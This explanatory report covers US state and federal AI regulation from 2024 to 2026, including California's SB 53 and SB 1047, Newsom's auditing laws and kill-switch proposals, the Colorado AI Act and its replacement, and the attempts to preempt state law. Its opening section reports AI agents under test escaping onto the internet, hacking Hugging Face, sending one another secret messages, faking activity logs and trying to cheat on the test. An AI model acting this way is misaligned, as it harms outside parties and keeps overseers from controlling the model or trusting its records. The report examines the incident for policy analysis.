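In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Mission Local reported that the agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had left secret messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the agents were looking for information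 that would help them cheat on the test.

OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The state's view is understandable. No one was reported hurt, and although the agents had deceived OpenAI, Mission Local notes that SB 53's reporting duties cover incidents outside an evaluation, and these agents were taking part in one. That exclusion makes sense for tests designed to provoke bad behavior, since developers would otherwise have to file a report whenever a test worked, but it makes much less sense once the agents have left the test and attacked another company. Even if Snow read the law correctly, its definition did not cover the kind of loss of control that legislators had worried about.

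Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill's text mostly supports him. Its definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls, with no exception for evaluations. However, the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that cheating on a test did not make mass casualties more likely. The state could have replied that agents able to escape and hack a company together might also hack a power grid, which seems to me the stronger argument.

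It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using dangerous models did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, so OpenAI could still have run the test. An annual audit might have found the weakness, depending on when it took place. The bill's clearer advantage was that its auditors could have seen whatever unredacted material they needed. The outside investigators OpenAI let in could examine only an 18-day period, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

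Two members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better. OpenAI, by contrast, changed its position on SB 53. In August it asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. Darren Kimura, an executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, pointed out that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb the costs. That is a fair reason to look closely at OpenAI's motives, but a rule that helps OpenAI against its rivals could still make its models safer.

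### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Legislators later rewrote the law to follow California's more closely. Developers must publish information about their safety protocols, including risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents to the state. KPMG says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that New York also adds an oversight office.

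Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 with the same core duties. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement California had dropped. The law requires stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and stops local governments from passing their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as a route to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Similar state laws are much easier for a developer to follow than conflicting ones, but they can also share the same gaps. If New York and Illinois define an incident as narrowly as California does, another break-in like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported in all three states.

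### California's laws of September 2026

Newsom signed two AI auditing bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system to designate independent organizations to assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because it feared a separate California standard. OpenAI supported them.

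Nine days later, in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom moved up the deadlines for carrying out both laws. He also asked for recommendations on whether to require independent verifiers inside large developers' labs, outside checks of safety reports, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The request suggests that the auditing laws don't already require developers to accept such verifiers. He also asked for recommendations on a wider definition of reportable incidents, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of what it should include.

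CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The bill included audits, a shutdown capability and a definition of incidents that probably covered the attack.

On 30 September Newsom signed a larger group of bills, mostly about how people use AI. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists their main provisions:

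- Employers may not rely only on AI to discipline or fire someone, and must disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff.
- Doctors and other licensed providers may use their own judgment when AI tools are involved in a patient's care.
- Lawyers may not hand over core legal work to AI.
- People may not remove digital watermarks that help show whether AI made an image or recording.
- Companies that make synthetic genes must verify their customers and check what genetic material they are sending.

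The employment and medical laws fit Newsom's 2024 view that regulation should depend on where a system is used. The gene-synthesis law deals with biological weapons, one of the main dangers SB 1047 was meant to address, at the point where someone needs physical material. It can therefore help regardless of which model gave the instructions, or whether the person used AI at all.

In November Newsom released the recommendations he had asked for. They include letting state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). That would go further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down their models but let them set the conditions for doing so. The legislature would have to pass these changes, and Newsom leaves office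 in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign or veto them.

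## Colorado's AI law and the federal attempts to stop state regulation

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on 17 May 2024, four months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It was the first state law against discrimination by AI systems across many industries, and the state has never enforced it. Legislators postponed it, a federal court paused it, and in May 2026 legislators passed a narrower replacement whose duties begin on 1 January 2027. Over the same two years, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws.

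### What the Colorado AI Act counted as discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. For example, if an employer bought a program to score resumes and then interviewed only the applicants with the highest scores, choosing whom to interview was a consequential decision.

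The program was a "high-risk" system because its score was a "substantial factor" in the decision. The score counted as one because it came from an AI system, helped the employer decide and could change the outcome. The law covered the program even if a manager had the final say.

Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful treatment or impact that disfavored people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. If a hiring program selected 30 of 100 male applicants but only 15 of 100 equally qualified women, that could count as discrimination even if nobody intended it. But the definition covered only unlawful treatment or impact, and existing law sometimes lets an employer keep a test with unequal results if the test measures something the job requires.

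A program can pick up a bias that nobody wrote into it. *Colorado becomes first state to try to regulate AI's hidden role* (Bedayn, 2024) describes a hiring program that Amazon trained on old resumes, mostly from men. The program marked down resumes that contained the word "women's" or listed women's colleges, and Amazon abandoned it. Christine Webber, a civil rights attorney, told Bedayn that human recruiters are biased too, but one person can only read so many resumes in a day.

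The definition made exceptions for a company testing its own system for bias or using AI to widen its pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

### What companies had to do

The act distinguished developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, from deployers, who use high-risk ones. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers of high-risk systems also had to:

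- give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data and limitations, and on how they had tested it for discrimination;
- publish a summary of the high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risks;
- warn the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

Deployers had to:

- run a risk-management program and assess each system every year;
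- tell people before a decision that an AI system would help to make it;
- give anyone who got an unfavorable decision the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible;
- report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and the yearly assessment if they met certain conditions, including not having trained the system on their own data.

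### AP's account of the signing

Bedayn reported that legislators in several states had introduced seven bills of this kind and that only Colorado's had passed. Connecticut's flagship bill failed because the governor opposed it. Polis signed Colorado's bill "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect".

Labor unions and academics doubted that companies would police themselves well enough to catch discrimination before it caused harm, while companies feared having to reveal trade secrets. AI companies had also pushed for the rule barring citizens from suing under the act, and generally got it.

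The act partly addressed the concern about trade secrets by letting companies withhold them, though a deployer that did so had to tell the consumer. Smaller Colorado AI companies had a stronger complaint, telling Bedayn that large companies could manage the requirements but startups might not. The exemption for small businesses covered only deployers, so a five-person startup that sold hiring software would have had the same paperwork as a large developer.

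These smaller companies wanted the state to strengthen its existing discrimination laws instead. Webber answered that those laws "don't work if we can't get at least some basic information". An applicant who doesn't know that a program rejected her has little reason to sue. Rumman Chowdhury, then the State Department's AI envoy, also thought lawsuits were too slow and expensive, and wanted accredited independent organizations to test systems for bias.

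### The delay, the lawsuit and the replacement

The duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the date to 30 June 2026. Polis signed the bill on 28 August 2025, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported on 28 April that the court had paused enforcement. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) confirms the pause. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had agreed to it, and the magistrate judge did not rule on whether the act was constitutional.

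Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The table compares how the two laws would apply to the employer with the resume program.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None added to existing discrimination law |
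| Yearly assessment for bias | Required | Not required |
| Notice that AI will help decide | Required | Required |
| After a rejection | Main reasons and the system's role | The system's role, within 30 days |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the state | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for companies that found and fixed it themselves | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |

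The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is more demanding in one respect because it requires a human reviewer to be trained, consider the relevant evidence, have the power to override the decision and not simply default to the program's output. It also voids contract terms that make one company cover the liability for another's discrimination.

Colorado's replacement law dropped the duty to look for patterns of discrimination. A rejected applicant can ask a person to reconsider her case, but she can't see that the program selected twice as many men as women. The employer can see this but no longer has to check. The unions' and academics' worry about catching discrimination early therefore applies even more strongly to the replacement.

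The replacement law's effective-date clause seems to delay the repeal of the old duties until 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading those duties took effect on 30 June 2026. This has made little practical difference, because only the attorney general can enforce them and the court order bars him from doing so.

The same order covers the replacement law. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterward. If he adopts the rules on the legal deadline of 1 January, xAI could wait until 29 January to file, and violations during the following weeks or months of argument would go unpunished. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*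 (2026) warns that the suit could delay the law's start. As of 16 November, the docket listed no injunction request.

### The ten-year moratorium

Congress can preempt, or displace, state law because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Congress can set a national standard that overrides state ones, or forbid states from regulating a subject. A president can't do this alone with an executive order, because executive orders direct federal agencies, not state governments.

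In May 2025, Brown and O'Brien reported, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill under which "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI for ten years. Existing state laws would have remained in place but been unenforceable. The clause would have blocked state rules on AI in business, research, schools, public utilities and even state government.

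The bill's sponsors were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. The Byrd Rule requires every part of a reconciliation bill to be mainly about the budget. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, told reporters that the moratorium sounded like "a policy change" and that he thought it was unlikely to survive.

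At a Senate hearing the week before, Sam Altman of OpenAI said a patchwork of regulations would be "quite burdensome" and asked for a single "light touch" federal framework. When Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year "learning period" without comprehensive state rules, Altman said he wasn't sure what that meant. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave measured support to "giving the country time" and wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and reviews before release.

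Brown and O'Brien noted that this was a change, "at least in tone", for both men. Altman had told Congress two years earlier that AI needed regulation, and in 2020 Smith had praised Washington state's law on facial recognition as a "significant breakthrough". The contrast is sharper for Smith, because he had welcomed the sort of state law that a moratorium would stop. Altman could consistently want federal regulation in both years, though he now wanted a lighter kind.

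### How the Senate came to vote 99–1

By the time Brown and O'Brien's story ran on 1 July, senators had tied the proposal to federal money. Only states that backed off AI regulation would have received certain subsidies for broadband internet or AI infrastructure. Technically this was no longer preemption, since a state could have kept its laws and given up the money. The change also made the proposal look more like a budget measure, which would have helped it comply with the Byrd Rule.

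Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It would have cut the period to five years and exempted some laws, including child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. Critics said the exemptions were weaker than they looked, because states still could not have enforced rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. For example, a state might not have been able to enforce a child-safety law that required expensive changes to a chatbot.

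Blackburn backed out, and on the night of 30 June she and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed deleting the whole provision. The Senate agreed after 4 a.m. by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep it.

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision after his compromise collapsed, and he said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, agreed that hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive.

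Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) attributes the moratorium's defeat to a campaign by Republican governors, the Heritage Foundation and activists who distrusted large technology companies, even though the White House and Republican leaders supported the measure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, blamed Republicans' "animus" toward those companies.

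### The patchwork argument

The supporters' case had four premises and a conclusion:

1. Without a federal law, states will pass many different AI laws.
2. Complying with all of them will slow American AI companies down.
3. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones may overtake them.
4. AI products cross state lines, so Congress should regulate them.
5. Congress should therefore stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

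States have passed many laws, but those laws do not necessarily conflict. The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their duties. Where two laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the stricter one everywhere. Compliance is much harder if one state requires what another forbids, but none of the supporters AP quoted gave an example of that.

Altman told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, replied that many other industries already deal with different state and local rules. Lucero was right that companies can manage, but reading and following even compatible laws costs money, and startups have fewer lawyers than OpenAI to do that work.

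On China, Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation said conservatives agreed on the goal but had "different prescriptions" for reaching it. The argument also depends on the kind of law, since strict limits on training large models might affect the race, but telling job applicants that a program scored their resumes seems unlikely to help a Chinese developer.

Republican senators such as Mike Rounds and Bernie Moreno based their case for federal control on Congress's power over interstate commerce. Congress has that power, but must still decide how much AI regulation to take over from the states. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted a limited federal law on national security and interstate commerce that left states free to protect their residents.

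The argument for the moratorium is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion, because Altman and Smith had asked for a federal framework and the moratorium did not contain one. Most of the moratorium's opponents focused on this. South Carolina's attorney general, Alan Wilson, complained that Washington wanted "to tie our hands" instead of offering solutions. He was one of dozens of attorneys general from both parties who wrote to Congress. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led most Republican governors in signing a letter against the proposal. Steyer said it offered "nothing in return at the federal level".

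Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, wrote to Congress that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". Garcia has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Her claim of "no accountability" was slightly overstated, since the moratorium targeted laws that regulate AI, not every lawsuit against an AI company. But she was right that Congress was offering no protections of its own.

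### Trump's order of December 2025

After Congress failed to act, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. According to Levy, the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. In the order, Trump also threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

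The order criticized Colorado's law by name, warning that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That overstates the 2024 act, which required reasonable care against unlawful differences, not equal results. The Justice Department made a more careful version of the argument when it joined xAI's suit. It said companies that feared liability would feel pressure to adjust their systems by race or sex before any court had found a violation. This is plausible, because a company often can't tell in advance which differences a court will find unlawful.

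xAI also attacked the exception for diversity efforts, which it said wrote discrimination into the law. The replacement has no such exception, and no definition of algorithmic discrimination either, so both plaintiffs will probably have to rewrite much of their case.

Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. Levy wrote in a survey published seven weeks later that the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state's AI law. That is true only in the sense that the government had joined someone else's suit instead of filing its own.

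### States, courts and Congress in 2026

Trump's order does not seem to have discouraged many legislators. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, including some from Republicans. Illinois legislators passed their frontier-model bill almost unanimously. Republican-led and Democratic-led states were also adopting narrower laws on chatbots and children, which may be safer from federal challenge because the White House had promised to leave child protection alone.

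California has so far done better in court against xAI than Colorado has. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that a federal judge refused to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A ruling there would not bind Colorado's courts, which are in a different circuit, but it could influence a challenge to the disclosure requirements in Colorado's new law.

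Members of Congress have moved toward pairing preemption with federal rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. Their draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Levy found that leading members of both parties had criticized it harshly.

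A Senate draft in September went much further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Steyer's complaint about the 2025 moratorium would not apply to this bill, at least for frontier models. But if the bill displaced every state AI law, a job applicant in Colorado could lose her right to an explanation and a human review, and the federal rules would address a different danger.

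Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of other AI bills were before Congress that month. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before, but saw no quick path to a law.
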